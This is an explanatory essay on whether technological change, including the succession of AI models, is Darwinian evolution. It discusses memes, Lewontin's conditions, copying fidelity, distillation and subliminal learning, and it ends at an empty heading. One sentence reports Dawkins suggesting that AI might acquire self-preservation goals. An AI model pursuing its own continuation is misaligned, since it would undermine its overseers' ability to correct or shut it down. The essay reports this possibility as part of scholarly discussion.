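# Is technological change a form of evolution? The meme analogy and its limits as a model of AI development

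## Memes, natural selection and how AI models are made

The evolutionary model of technology holds that tools, machines and techniques develop by a process like the one that shapes living things. Makers copy earlier designs, the copies differ, and some designs spread while others die out. The view is nearly as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). It gained much of its present vocabulary when the British biologist Richard Dawkins (1976), in the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. The view has since been applied to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers release a succession of models, each drawing on the ones before. What biologists know about evolution might help to forecast how fast AI will improve, in what direction and with what traits, but only if this succession is evolution in more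 than a figurative sense.

### Dawkins's proposal

*The Selfish Gene* is mostly about animals and plants, and it argues that natural selection acts at bottom on genes. In the closing chapter, Dawkins says that genes are special because they are replicators. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of its own structure, so that differences between versions pass on to the copies. This definition does not require DNA, or even chemistry. Dawkins was willing to bet that life anywhere in the universe evolves by the differential survival of replicators, and he suggested that a second kind of replicator had already appeared on Earth, in human culture.

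A meme is something that spreads as one person copies it from another, such as a tune, an idea, or a way of making pots or building arches. Richard Dawkins listed engineering and technology among the things that evolve in historical time, but he began with cases where the descent is easy to see. Chaucer could not hold a conversation with a modern Englishman, yet some twenty generations connect them, and each generation could talk to the next. On islands off New Zealand, P. F. Jenkins found that male saddlebacks, a species of bird, shared about nine songs. Young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Occasionally a bird made a mistake in copying a song, and younger birds learned the altered version accurately.

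Dawkins argued that successful memes need the same qualities as successful genes: longevity, fecundity (many copies) and copying-fidelity. He thought fecundity could be roughly measured, for example by counting citations of a scientific idea or a shoe shop's sales of a style. He admitted to being "on shaky ground" about fidelity, since people reword and blend what they pass on, and critics of memes have raised this objection ever since.

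The radical part of Dawkins's proposal is that a cultural trait may have spread simply because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits the people who adopt it. A gene for celibacy would soon disappear, but the habit of celibacy could still flourish if unmarried priests have more time to recruit the next priests. His notes to the 1989 edition give a more everyday example. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everybody sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins guesses that the *s* and *k* sounds carry across a noisy room to children who are learning the words by ear. If so, the altered line could spread even if nobody preferred it or benefited from it.

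In those notes he also argued, under the name "universal Darwinism", that no rival theory could even in principle explain the organised complexity of life, on this planet or any other. This was a claim about replicators in general. He wrote that he was not sure whether human culture has what it takes "to get a form of Darwinism going"; his purpose had been to reduce the importance given to the gene. He also admitted that he had been wrong about how harmful self-copying computer programs would arise. He had foreseen such programs but supposed that they would have to appear by accident, through errors in copying legitimate ones. By 1989 computer viruses had infected his own hard disc twice in a year, and malicious programmers had written them on purpose, so the variation came from design rather than copying errors.

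### Lewontin's conditions

Replicators are not the only route to a theory of evolution that covers more than biology. Six years before the meme, the American geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction).
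3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

A population will evolve while all three conditions hold. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* discusses a later version, from 1985, in which Lewontin required only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The chapter treats that version as a conditional statement about what to expect of a population that meets the conditions, and leaves open which populations meet them.

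Because the principles are conditional, they apply to any population that meets the conditions, biological or not. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he said explicitly that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genetic inheritance. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Any change in a population that comes about through variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction is a Darwinian process.

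A small invented example shows the conditions at work. The cutlers of a town make knives in two designs, straight and curved, and each apprentice learns the trade by copying a knife from the workshop. At the start one knife in ten is curved. In each round of copying a straight knife serves as the model for one new knife on average, a curved knife for 1.2, and the old knives wear out. If *p* is the share of curved knives now, the share after the next round is

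*p′* = 1.2*p* / (1.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*)).

The curved design's share rises from 10% to about 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. No cutler has to decide that knives should be curved or know why apprentices choose the curved ones. But the rise stops if any one condition is missing. If the knives are identical, there is nothing to select. If apprentices copy both designs equally often, the shares change only by chance. And if apprentices ignore the knife on the bench and invent their own designs, the popularity of curved knives in one round has no effect on the next.

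The numbers 1.2 and 1.0 are the fitnesses of the two designs. Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, and it is easy to confuse with quality. The equation is the same whether curved knives spread because they cut better or because they snap sooner, so that customers buy replacements more often and apprentices see more of them.

Fitness also depends on surroundings. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiply with the help of an enzyme. With an inhibiting chemical in the tube, the ordinary molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mixture that started with equal numbers of each would have roughly 1,450 mutants for every ordinary molecule after 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every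 minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

Biologists often picture this process as a fitness landscape, a map from possible designs to their fitness. A map of all possible knives could be a plain with longer blades to the north and more curved ones to the east, where the height of the ground at each spot shows the fitness of the knife there. Improving a knife by small changes is then a climb. The climb can end on a local peak, a design that no small change improves, even if a higher peak, such as a folding knife, lies across a valley. Selection working on small variations alone will tend to stay on the local peak, but a cutler who can imagine a hinge may reach the higher one. The landscape can also change, as it did in Spiegelman's tubes whenever somebody added the inhibitor.

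### Three meanings of "technology evolves"

People who say that technology evolves may mean that it changes gradually, that it changes by a Darwinian process, or that it consists of selfish replicators. The first claim is the weakest and the third is the strongest, but people often treat evidence for the first as evidence for the third.

Gradual change means only that new devices are modifications of older ones. Finding intermediate forms supports it and finding a device with no precursor weakens it, but neither shows whether selection produced the changes. An engineer who followed a plan to improve a single pump every year for forty years would leave a gradual record without a population of competing variants.

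To show that a change was Darwinian, one has to count which designs existed side by side and how often each served as a model for later ones, then check whether the differences in copying account for the change. Suppose that knives grow longer over a century. Apprentices may have copied long knives more often than short ones, which would be selection. Or they may have copied both equally often, each making his own blade a little longer than the model because steel had become cheap. The knives in a museum would look much the same in either case, even though selection played no part in the second. Most real histories probably mix the two processes, so a change can be more or less Darwinian.

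The selfish-replicator claim needs still more evidence. Its supporters have to find features that help a design spread without benefiting its users, or even while harming them, as with the extra words in "Auld Lang Syne". They also have to show that copying is faithful enough to preserve such features over many rounds. If designs spread only because buyers find them useful, referring to the design's own advantage adds little to an ordinary history of what people wanted.

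If technology contains selfish replicators, it undergoes a Darwinian process. But a Darwinian process does not require selfish replicators, since Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not call for a gene-like unit. Whether change is gradual is a separate question from both. An inventor who joins two existing machines may make a large change in one step, and selection can act on the result.

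The forerunners of the idea differ along these lines. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that humans were breeding and that would one day rule them. The American historian George Basalla was more cautious. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) he traced famous inventions to their antecedents, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin to an older Indian device, and he attributed selection to people with economic, military and cultural motives. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, follows Dawkins much further, counting money, financial institutions and scientific theories as memes and as replicators in the full sense. Elsewhere she has argued that digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human help is a "third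 replicator", after genes and memes. Basalla's case histories lend her little support, because they show inventions descending from earlier ones with people doing the selecting.

Dawkins's May 2026 essay, "Is AI the next phase of evolution? Claude appears to be conscious", seems to be mainly about consciousness and the Turing test, judging by Haggstrom's discussion of it in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. But in Seoul that September, according to Thu Vân's *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins*, he compared the rise of AI with the origin of complex cells and of language, and said that Darwinian selection "inevitably follows" wherever there is a self-replicating entity.

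That claim is stronger than the one in the 1976 chapter, which also required "certain other conditions" to hold. It is also about memes, and Dawkins called the internet and AI algorithms an ideal ecosystem for them. An ecosystem for replicators need not itself be a replicator, so saying that AI models evolve is a further claim. In *Dawkins’s leap of faith*, he granted to Hoskin that brains come from evolution and these machines from human design. BigGo ファイナンス's *ドーキンス氏「AIに自己保存の目標が生まれる可能性も…人間の武器は驚異と懐疑」* (2026), a Japanese news item about an interview before the Seoul event, reports him saying that the direction of AI's evolution can be predicted in principle, but that he doubts actual attempts to do so, as he does in biology.

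### How an AI model comes about

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. They contain billions or more of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how the network behaves. Developers begin with an architecture, the plan that fixes how many weights there are and how the calculations connect. The weights start as random values. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and works out which small adjustment to each weight would reduce that error. After trillions of words, the random numbers have become a working model of language.

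Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected material, such as examples of good answers, human ratings of its replies, or problems with checkable solutions. This produces a descendant with slightly different weights. Developers compare candidates on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and drop the weak ones. Finally, they release a model, either as a service that runs on their own computers or as a file of weights that anyone can download.

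Training improves a model through many small changes, but it is usually not a Darwinian process. There is one set of weights rather than a population of rivals, and the program calculates each adjustment to reduce the error. This is more like an apprentice improving with practice. Some engineers do solve problems with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, vary them and keep the best scorers, but the success of these programs does not show that the AI industry as a whole evolves.

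If there is a Darwinian process in AI, then, it must run over some population, and there are several to choose from.

| Individual | Parent | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy of a model | The stored file of weights | Each new copy started |
| A set of weights | The model that developers fine-tuned | A round of fine-tuning |
| A design: architecture, data and training method | Every earlier design that the developers drew on | A cycle of training and release |

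How well natural selection describes AI models depends on whether the population consists of running copies, fine-tuned models or designs. Running copies of one model start from identical weights, so they have almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. Fine-tuned models fit Lewontin's conditions far better: each has a known parent, inherits nearly all of its behaviour from it, and may leave many descendants or none. Designs vary a great deal, but their parentage is mixed, because developers borrow from rivals as freely as from their own earlier work.

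The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates questions about replicators, which are copied, from questions about interactors, whose interactions with their surroundings determine which replicators leave more copies. In AI, the weights are the obvious candidate for the replicator, since a computer can copy them exactly. The interactor is the running system that customers use and judge.

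Even so, the most important successions in AI don't have to involve copying weights. When a company trains a new flagship model from fresh random values, the model inherits code, data, methods and the experience of the staff, but none of its predecessor's weights. This can be true even when the two models have consecutive version numbers.

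## Copying: what passes from one design to the next

Saying what a design inherits is no easier for older technologies than for AI. When an apprentice makes a knife like his master's, he may have inherited the pattern of the knife, the method of making it, or the knowledge of steel behind both. On inheritance, Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents, so they don't settle which of these was passed on. The difference matters because people copy some of these things far more faithfully than others, and selection can build only on what copying preserves.

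### Artefacts, techniques or memes

The historian George Basalla, who traced inventions to their antecedents, treated artefacts themselves as the things that evolve. According to Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, Basalla likened types of artefact to species and single hammers or steam engines to members of a species. Later hammers inherit from earlier ones in the sense that they resemble them. Basalla conceded that hammers do not reproduce, since people have to make each one, and he proposed no equivalent of the gene. The philosopher Tim Lewens has objected to evolutionary theories of technology on this ground. MacIntyre (2015), whose dissertation defends such a theory, says the most notable of Lewens's points is the lack of a robust account of how artefacts reproduce. Anyone can see the shape of a finished knife, but much of what its maker needed to know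 is hidden, such as how hot the steel was when the smith plunged it into water.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr therefore made the technique the thing that evolves. A technique is a set of instructions for getting a result, and some techniques, such as washing one's hands or training an animal, may need no artefact. Mokyr held that techniques rest on what he called useful knowledge, meaning observations, regularities and laws of nature. He compared useful knowledge to an organism's genes and techniques to its body. For example, the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids led to the techniques of bleeding and purging patients with fever. Brey reports that Mokyr admitted the comparison is loose. An animal carries its own genes, but a person can master a technique even if the knowledge behind it is in a book or in somebody else's head, or if everyone has forgotten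 it.

The anthropologist Robert Aunger defended the idea of memes but wanted a stricter definition than Dawkins had given. In *What's the matter with memes?*, he sets four conditions for replication. The source must help to cause the copy, the copy must resemble it, the resemblance must come from information in the source, and the two must exist together for some time. He tests these conditions on a case in which one machine reads a gene and prints it as a string of letters, and a second machine uses the printout to build the same stretch of DNA. The printout carries the information but cannot make a protein, so Aunger denies that it is a gene. In his view, the second machine has reconstructed the gene from a description, and readers likewise reconstruct an author's ideas in their own minds from the page. If memes exist, then, they exist in brains, and knives and manuals are only materials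 for rebuilding them.

These theories lead to different conclusions about real cases. Suppose a town's last cutler dies and a museum keeps his knives. If artefacts are what evolves, a stranger who later imitates the knives continues the line. If techniques are what evolves, the line has ended, unless the stranger happens to discover the same way of working.

Critics of memes also ask how large a unit of culture is. Blackmore is relaxed about this and counts both the four opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and recordings of the whole work, since people copy both. Aunger replies that a definition broad enough to explain everything explains nothing. But a theory of cultural evolution can do without units. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 and that works for anything one can measure:

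Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f* Δ*z*)

Here *z* might be the length of a knife's blade and *z̄* the average length in the town. The number *f* is how often apprentices copy a given knife, relative to the average knife, and Δ*z* is how much longer or shorter the copies are than the original. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures how copying itself changes the trait. If half the knives are 10 cm long and half 14 cm, and apprentices copy the long ones 10% more than average and the short ones 10% less, the average grows by 0.2 cm in one round. It grows by the same amount if apprentices copy both kinds equally but make every blade 0.2 cm longer than the original. Much of the argument about memes is about which term is usually larger.

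### How faithful the copying must be

Dawkins was least sure of himself on copying-fidelity, which matters more the longer a recipe is. Suppose a good knife takes *L* steps to make, an apprentice gets each step wrong with probability *u*, and one wrong step spoils the recipe permanently. The apprentice then learns the whole recipe correctly with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. If *u* is 1%, a recipe of 20 steps survives one copying 82% of the time, and a recipe of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

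Selection can make up the loss if cutlers who know the right recipe attract more apprentices. Say they train twice as many as cutlers with a spoiled one. While the right recipe is rare, its share of the trade is multiplied in each round by about

2 × (1 − *u*)^*L*,

and it dies out if this number is below 1. With *u* at 1% that happens at about 69 steps. A recipe of 20 steps would settle at about 64% of the town's cutlers, a recipe of 50 steps at 21%, and a recipe of 70 steps would disappear, even though cutlers who know it still attract twice as many apprentices. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

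A better recipe raises the threshold surprisingly little. With a tenfold advantage instead of a twofold one, the longest recipe that can last has about 229 steps. Keeping the twofold advantage but cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, allows about 693. Checking helps even more. If an apprentice watches his master make three knives, and at each step does what he thinks he saw at least twice, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03% and the threshold rises to about 2,300 steps. The calculation underestimates how long a recipe can be, since most real recipes tolerate a few slips and some slips are improvements, but it explains why long and exact instructions need writing, proofreading or some other form of correction to last.

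### Copying or rebuilding

Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist, thinks memetics has a more basic problem than copying errors. He compares a scribble with a slightly crooked five-pointed star. Each is passed down a line of people, who copy the previous drawing in turn. As Blackmore retells it, the scribble degenerates from one copy to the next, while the crooked star drifts towards a regular star, because people recognise it and draw the star they already know. The likeness between the stars comes mostly from the people drawing them, even though it looks like excellent copying. This is not replication by Aunger's conditions, which require the resemblance to come from information in the source. Sperber argues more generally in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that each item in a chain can help to produce a very similar next one without any memetic inheritance.

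Sperber calls forms such as the regular star "attractors". If people's minds pull every idea towards a few attractors, the copying term in Price's equation is large and selection among variants has little effect. The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly argued in *The Trouble with Memes* that faithful transmission is the exception in culture and that ideas mutate constantly as people communicate.

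Dawkins drew the opposite lesson from the drawings. Someone could sort a heap of the scribbles into the order they were drawn, because each copy adds errors, but no one could do this with the stars. He argued that people who know what a star should look like correct the errors as they copy, which makes the copying more faithful. Blackmore distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. A singer who imitates what she hears copies the product, and her mistakes pass to whoever imitates her. A factory that presses every disc of a film from one master copies the instructions, so a scratch on one disc never reaches another.

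In the most careful reply to Sperber, Henrich and Boyd accepted for the sake of argument that people copy badly and that attractors are strong, then used three models to show that his conclusions do not follow from those assumptions.

Their model of strong attractors supports Dawkins's reading of the stars. They illustrate it with farm tenancies in Illinois, where landowners and farmers nearly always divide the crop either equally or two to one. A learner who sees an unusual division will probably mistake it for one of these two. Soon everybody holds one view or the other, and the two views behave like exact replicators. If people are slightly more inclined to imitate those who hold one view, that view takes over. Selection can therefore operate even when attractors are strong, as long as there are at least two.

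Another of Henrich and Boyd's models deals with inaccurate copying. Learners misread which of two ideas, A or B, a person holds 20% of the time. If each learner copied a single person, a town in which 80% believed A would drop to 68% in one round and 52% in five, without any selection. If each learner instead looks at ten people and adopts the idea that seems most common among them, the individual mistakes largely cancel. Where nearly everyone agrees, only about 2% of learners end up with the wrong idea. By a rough calculation of the error threshold, a twofold advantage protects a recipe of only three steps when learners get each step wrong 20% of the time, but one of about 34 steps when the error rate is 2%. That rate is still far higher than in DNA copying. Henrich and Boyd concede that only similarly strong selection can then build up adaptations, though they think selection in culture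 usually is that strong.

The last model has no exact copies at all. Every learner imitates the most skilled person in the group, typically does worse by an amount *α*, and occasionally does better by luck. The spread of the results is *β*. Average skill rises if the number of learners exceeds

*N\** = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If the typical loss is five times the spread, a group needs about 83 learners to improve, and each increase of one in that ratio multiplies the number by 2.7. Varied mistakes help because they give the next round of learners a better model to imitate. Henrich used the same reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, after their population fell.

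The models show that a community could keep and improve its techniques without gene-like memes, and Aunger came to accept this. He ended by doubting that memes in the strict sense exist, and he warned against taking the stability of a tradition as evidence for them. The models do not show that real learners sample ten people or can tell who is the most skilled.

### The failure of memetics

By then the attempt to found a science of memes had ended. The *Journal of Memetics* appeared from 1997 to 2005 and closed because it received too few good submissions. Bruce Edmonds, one of its editors, had warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that academics would abandon a framework that delivered no usable results. In the last issue he reported that this had happened. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), a blog post that quotes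 him at length, sets out his distinction between a broad approach, which models social change with evolutionary tools, and a narrow one, which depends on a close analogy between memes and genes. Edmonds thought the broad approach was doing well under other names and the narrow one had failed. Its followers had mostly redescribed familiar facts, and had tried to explain religion or consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models.

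Edmonds also called memetics a "short-lived fad" and supported this with a plot of citations. Tim Tyler, who defends memetics, disputes the plot and points out that it was the article's only empirical evidence. His complaint about the plot is fair, but the charge doesn't depend on it. Aunger, who had more reason than most to hope memetics would succeed, found no significant body of empirical research on memes apart from some work on birdsong.

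One of the better tests came later, from chain messages on Facebook. Before the site had a Share button, users passed these on by pasting them into their own posts, sometimes with changes. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic and colleagues treated each wording as a variant and measured each message's mutation rate, the proportion of copies that introduced a new edit. They compared the results with the Yule process, a mathematical model in which a single variant multiplies and each copy has a fixed chance of starting a new variant. For messages with low mutation rates, the model predicts that the number of copies per variant follows a power law with an exponent near 2, so variants with ten times as many copies are roughly a hundred times rarer, and the Facebook data fitted this. The study also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally copies were divided among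 variants. Among messages with over 1,000 variants that spread mainly through the network, the correlation between this coefficient and the mutation rate was −0.97, meaning that the more faithfully users copied a message, the more a few wordings dominated.

This is about as gene-like as culture gets, because the computer did the copying. Nobody had to understand a message to paste it, so Sperber's objection hardly applies. The fit to the Yule process doesn't show that some wordings spread better than others, because in that process every copy has the same chance of producing the next one. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) adds that the analysis covered only very low and very high mutation rates, and that the Share button has since made pasting largely obsolete.

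### Copying in AI

Weights are the clearest case of exact copying in technology. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits. By the same calculation as for the cutlers, half of its copies will be perfect only if fewer than about one bit in 1.6 trillion is miscopied. Computers achieve this with a program that computes a short number from the original file, does the same for the copy, and fetches the file again if the two numbers differ.

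Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, deny that culture has anything like a germline, the cells that pass on an animal's genes and are barely affected by its experiences. A model's weights file comes close to one. Conversations with a running copy do not change the stored file unless the developers choose to train on them, and the next copy starts from that file. In Price's equation, the copying term is zero for plain copies of a model and becomes large when developers deliberately fine-tune it.

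Methods are copied much less exactly. A team that reads about a rival's training method learns the main steps, but seldom the full data, every setting or the tricks that the engineers never wrote down. It fills the gaps from its own experience, much as Aunger's reader rebuilds an author's ideas. A method that fits into a sentence, such as training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, can survive being rebuilt many times because competent engineers will fill in the details in similar ways. A finely balanced mixture of training data is more like the scribble. Main ideas therefore persist through a lineage of designs far better than details do, and anyone who measures inheritance in AI has to say which of the two they mean.

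Text can also pass from model to model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a text written by a person, passed its version to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this to form a chain of 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it), and ran five chains for each combination, for a total of 1,800. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They looked for attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. A slope near 1 means that differences between the starting texts survive, and a slope near 0 means that all the texts end up alike.

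Sperber's attractors appeared in every combination. They were strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing. Models pulled texts in different directions, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten them and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. Looser instructions made the pull stronger, so it was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning and strongest when they had to continue it. The result of a single step did not always predict the result of the chain. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. These models are now small or old, and newer ones may pull texts in other directions. Every text in a chain has exactly one descendant, so the chains leave out selection and isolate the copying term.

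Drift of this kind can create order as well as destroy it. *Searching for Structure* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models were given a random artificial vocabulary for coloured shapes, and each generation of models learned part of the previous generation's language. Communication between models had already made the language more regular. In one vocabulary printed in the paper, every word for two objects ends in "pepi" and every word for three in "pitite". Learners need rules to guess the words they weren't taught, so regular words survive partial copying that would destroy arbitrary ones.

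Distillation goes further, because it trains the receiving model's weights to match another model's output. In Blackmore's terms, it copies the product. Developers call the source the teacher and the receiver the student, and they expect the student to acquire whatever the examples demonstrate. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can also acquire traits the examples don't demonstrate, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although no animal appeared in its training examples.

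The effect would matter to the analogy with genes because it passes on a trait that nobody selected and that no reader of the data could see. But it now looks fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, with 10,000 lists of numbers per data set and 5,000 answers per test. Like Cloud and colleagues in their open-model tests, they used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how complex a change it can make. In one test, they tried to pass on a love of wolves to a Qwen model. This student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of a student's weights, the effect disappeared.

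It also depended on the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a user's question. A student trained with a prompt that named it ChatGPT chose wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt named it Qwen instead. A trait this sensitive to the prompt is unlikely to last through many rounds of distillation by developers who use different prompts and methods. Nief and colleagues did not test the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

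## Variation: blind trial and deliberate design

Copying preserves designs, but it doesn't explain where new ones come from. The most common objection to the evolutionary model is that mutations are blind, while engineers know what they want and plan how to get it. If planning explains most new designs, a historian of technology needs to know what engineers were thinking and has little use for biology.

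### What "blind" means

The phrase "blind variation and selective retention" comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that people gain knowledge this way. They try out ideas, often only in their heads, without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do. Campbell drew on older writers such as Alexander Bain and did not cite Darwin. Bain had published a similar theory of creativity in 1855, four years before the *Origin*. Darwin bought Bain's book but never read it, according to Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022).

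Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to promote Campbell's theory, admits that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. He also admits that he added to the confusion by treating blind variations as random. A search can be blind without being random. A thief who tries every combination of a lock in order, from 0000 to 9999, is searching blindly because the right number is no more likely to come up early than any other. Mutations are not random in every respect either, since some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. Biologists call them blind because an animal's need for a mutation does not make that mutation more likely.

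Variation is blind if helpful variants turn up no more often than their share of all possible variants. This makes blindness a matter of degree. Suppose that one in 1,000 possible changes to a knife would improve it, but a cutler's changes improve it one time in 20. His guesses succeed fifty times as often as blind ones would, although 19 out of 20 still fail. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence of blindness unless one knows how often blind guesses would succeed.

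Simonton has a different measure, which he applies to single ideas. He scores how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

*s* = *puv*

Here *p* is the probability that the person thinks of the idea straight away, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well the person knew this beforehand. A cutler who sharpens a blunt knife scores nearly 1 on all three. Suppose instead that an inventor tries an unusual idea on a hunch and it works well. With *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, its sightedness is 0.045. An idea that fails has *u* = 0, so the formula counts it as completely blind, however good the reasons for trying it. Comparing a person's success rate with that of uninformed guesses avoids this problem.

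### Guided variation and Lamarck

The opposite of blind variation has a name too. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson described "guided variation", in which people copy a trait, improve it through their own experience, and pass on the improved version. If *z* is the average length of a blade in the town, *H* the best length and *g* the fraction of the gap that each apprentice closes, the average in the next round is

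*z′* = *z* + *g*(*H* − *z*).

If blades start at 10 cm, the best length is 20 cm and *g* is 10%, the average length reaches about 15 cm after seven rounds and 19 cm after twenty-two. This requires no selection, but the equation doesn't specify how an apprentice finds his improvement. He may have reasoned it out, or he may have spoiled a dozen blades before one came out better. Variation can therefore be fairly blind for each apprentice even when it looks guided across the town as a whole.

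Many writers call culture "Lamarckian" because people pass on what they have learned. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals change their bodies through use and effort and that their young inherit the changes. The label fits cultural inheritance, since an apprentice who discovers a better way to harden steel can teach it the next day, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. Knowledge can also flow from inventions back to theories. Brey notes that Mokyr's theory allows for this, as when early steam engines, built before anyone had worked out the science of heat, influenced theoretical physics.

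The label "Lamarckian" is misleading because it combines two ideas that can occur separately in culture, that descendants inherit acquired changes and that those changes meet a need. A cutler who injures his thumb may start to hold his hammer oddly, and his apprentices may copy the grip, inheriting an acquired trait that helps nobody. A geneticist who edits an embryo's DNA to prevent a disease guides variation toward a need without any inheritance of acquired traits.

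A trait can be called "acquired" only where inherited instructions are distinct from the body built from them. According to Brey, Dawkins denied that memes have this distinction. If the instructions themselves evolve, a change to them is simply a mutation, which may or may not have been blind. The same applies to AI, because whatever a set of weights acquires in fine-tuning passes to every later copy, including behaviors the developers never intended.

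### Can evolution include foresight?

Brey thinks the usual objection relies on a standard of blindness that even biological evolution doesn't meet. Animals choose mates, predators choose prey, and parents choose which of their young to feed, often with some expectation of what will follow. Dog breeders look much further ahead, yet biologists can describe the history of dogs in the same terms as the history of wolves. Brey compares a designer to a breeder. The designer aims at a product with certain properties, has to make compromises because of materials and circumstances, and has even less control over whether anybody will want the result. Manuals and user training give the designer only limited influence over that.

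On this view, designers supply the variants for a process that none of them controls. Brey still considers their intentions relevant. A designer's wish for an easy grip may explain why a pan has a curved handle, but one designer's wishes explain only a small part of why cookware changed over a century.

Most of the animals in Brey's examples, however, are choosing among other animals. A peahen choosing a mate does not design her chicks, and Brey grants that wild rabbits don't mate in order to produce a particular coat. His examples show foresight in selection but not in variation. This is a serious gap, because Darwin's achievement was to explain how useful structures could arise without anyone proposing them. When knowledgeable people propose most of the variants, a theory of selection has less to explain.

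The American philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to the objection by doubting how much designers contribute. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he quoted the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Alain argued that every boat is copied from another and a very bad one sinks before anyone copies it, so "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". A builder in such a tradition can build an excellent hull without being able to explain why it is excellent. Dennett thought inventors' genius explains far less of culture than people imagine. He made an exception for computing, which he considered a clear case of "top-down intelligent design", giving the example of a lift controller whose engineer had foreseen every contingency.

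Edward Lee, a computer scientist, rejects the exception in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an opinion piece for Communications of the ACM. He argues that lifts are simple, whereas nobody designed the internet as a whole. The US military paid for a few of its protocols, which came out of many failed experiments, and competing companies produced most of the rest. Programmers assemble modules that other people wrote, in languages that have lasted longer than competing ones. Lee compares programmers to breeders, and even to predators, which shape other species by killing some of their members. In a longer version for his website, Plato and the Nerd, his example is Microsoft, which built its own browser into Windows free of charge to kill off competing browsers.

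Dennett and Lee are persuasive about technologies for which people can tolerate repeated failures. They are less persuasive about cases like the uranium bomb. By 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos were so sure of its design that they never set off a complete one before the United States dropped it on Hiroshima. They had tested the parts, but there were no earlier uranium bombs whose successful designs they could copy. Like Brey's peahen, Lee's predators don't help explain the design, because they remove variants but don't introduce new ones.

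Campbell's followers answer that the physicists' knowledge came from earlier experiments, many of which had failed, and that the people who designed those experiments had learned from still earlier ones. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web page that follows Campbell, postulates that every case of foresight must be explainable in this way. That may be true as a history of knowledge, but it doesn't make the design of the bomb a blind search. The physicists needed so few attempts because of what they had already learned.

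Another way to save the theory is to broaden the meaning of "blind". Campbell discussed the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems. One of its rules was to keep any step that made a formula more similar to the one it had to prove. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes and disputes a reading of Campbell in which such a program counts as blind insofar as its rules of thumb might be wrong. But nearly every rule in engineering might be wrong, so this definition would count nearly all deliberate design as blind.

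### The wheel experiment

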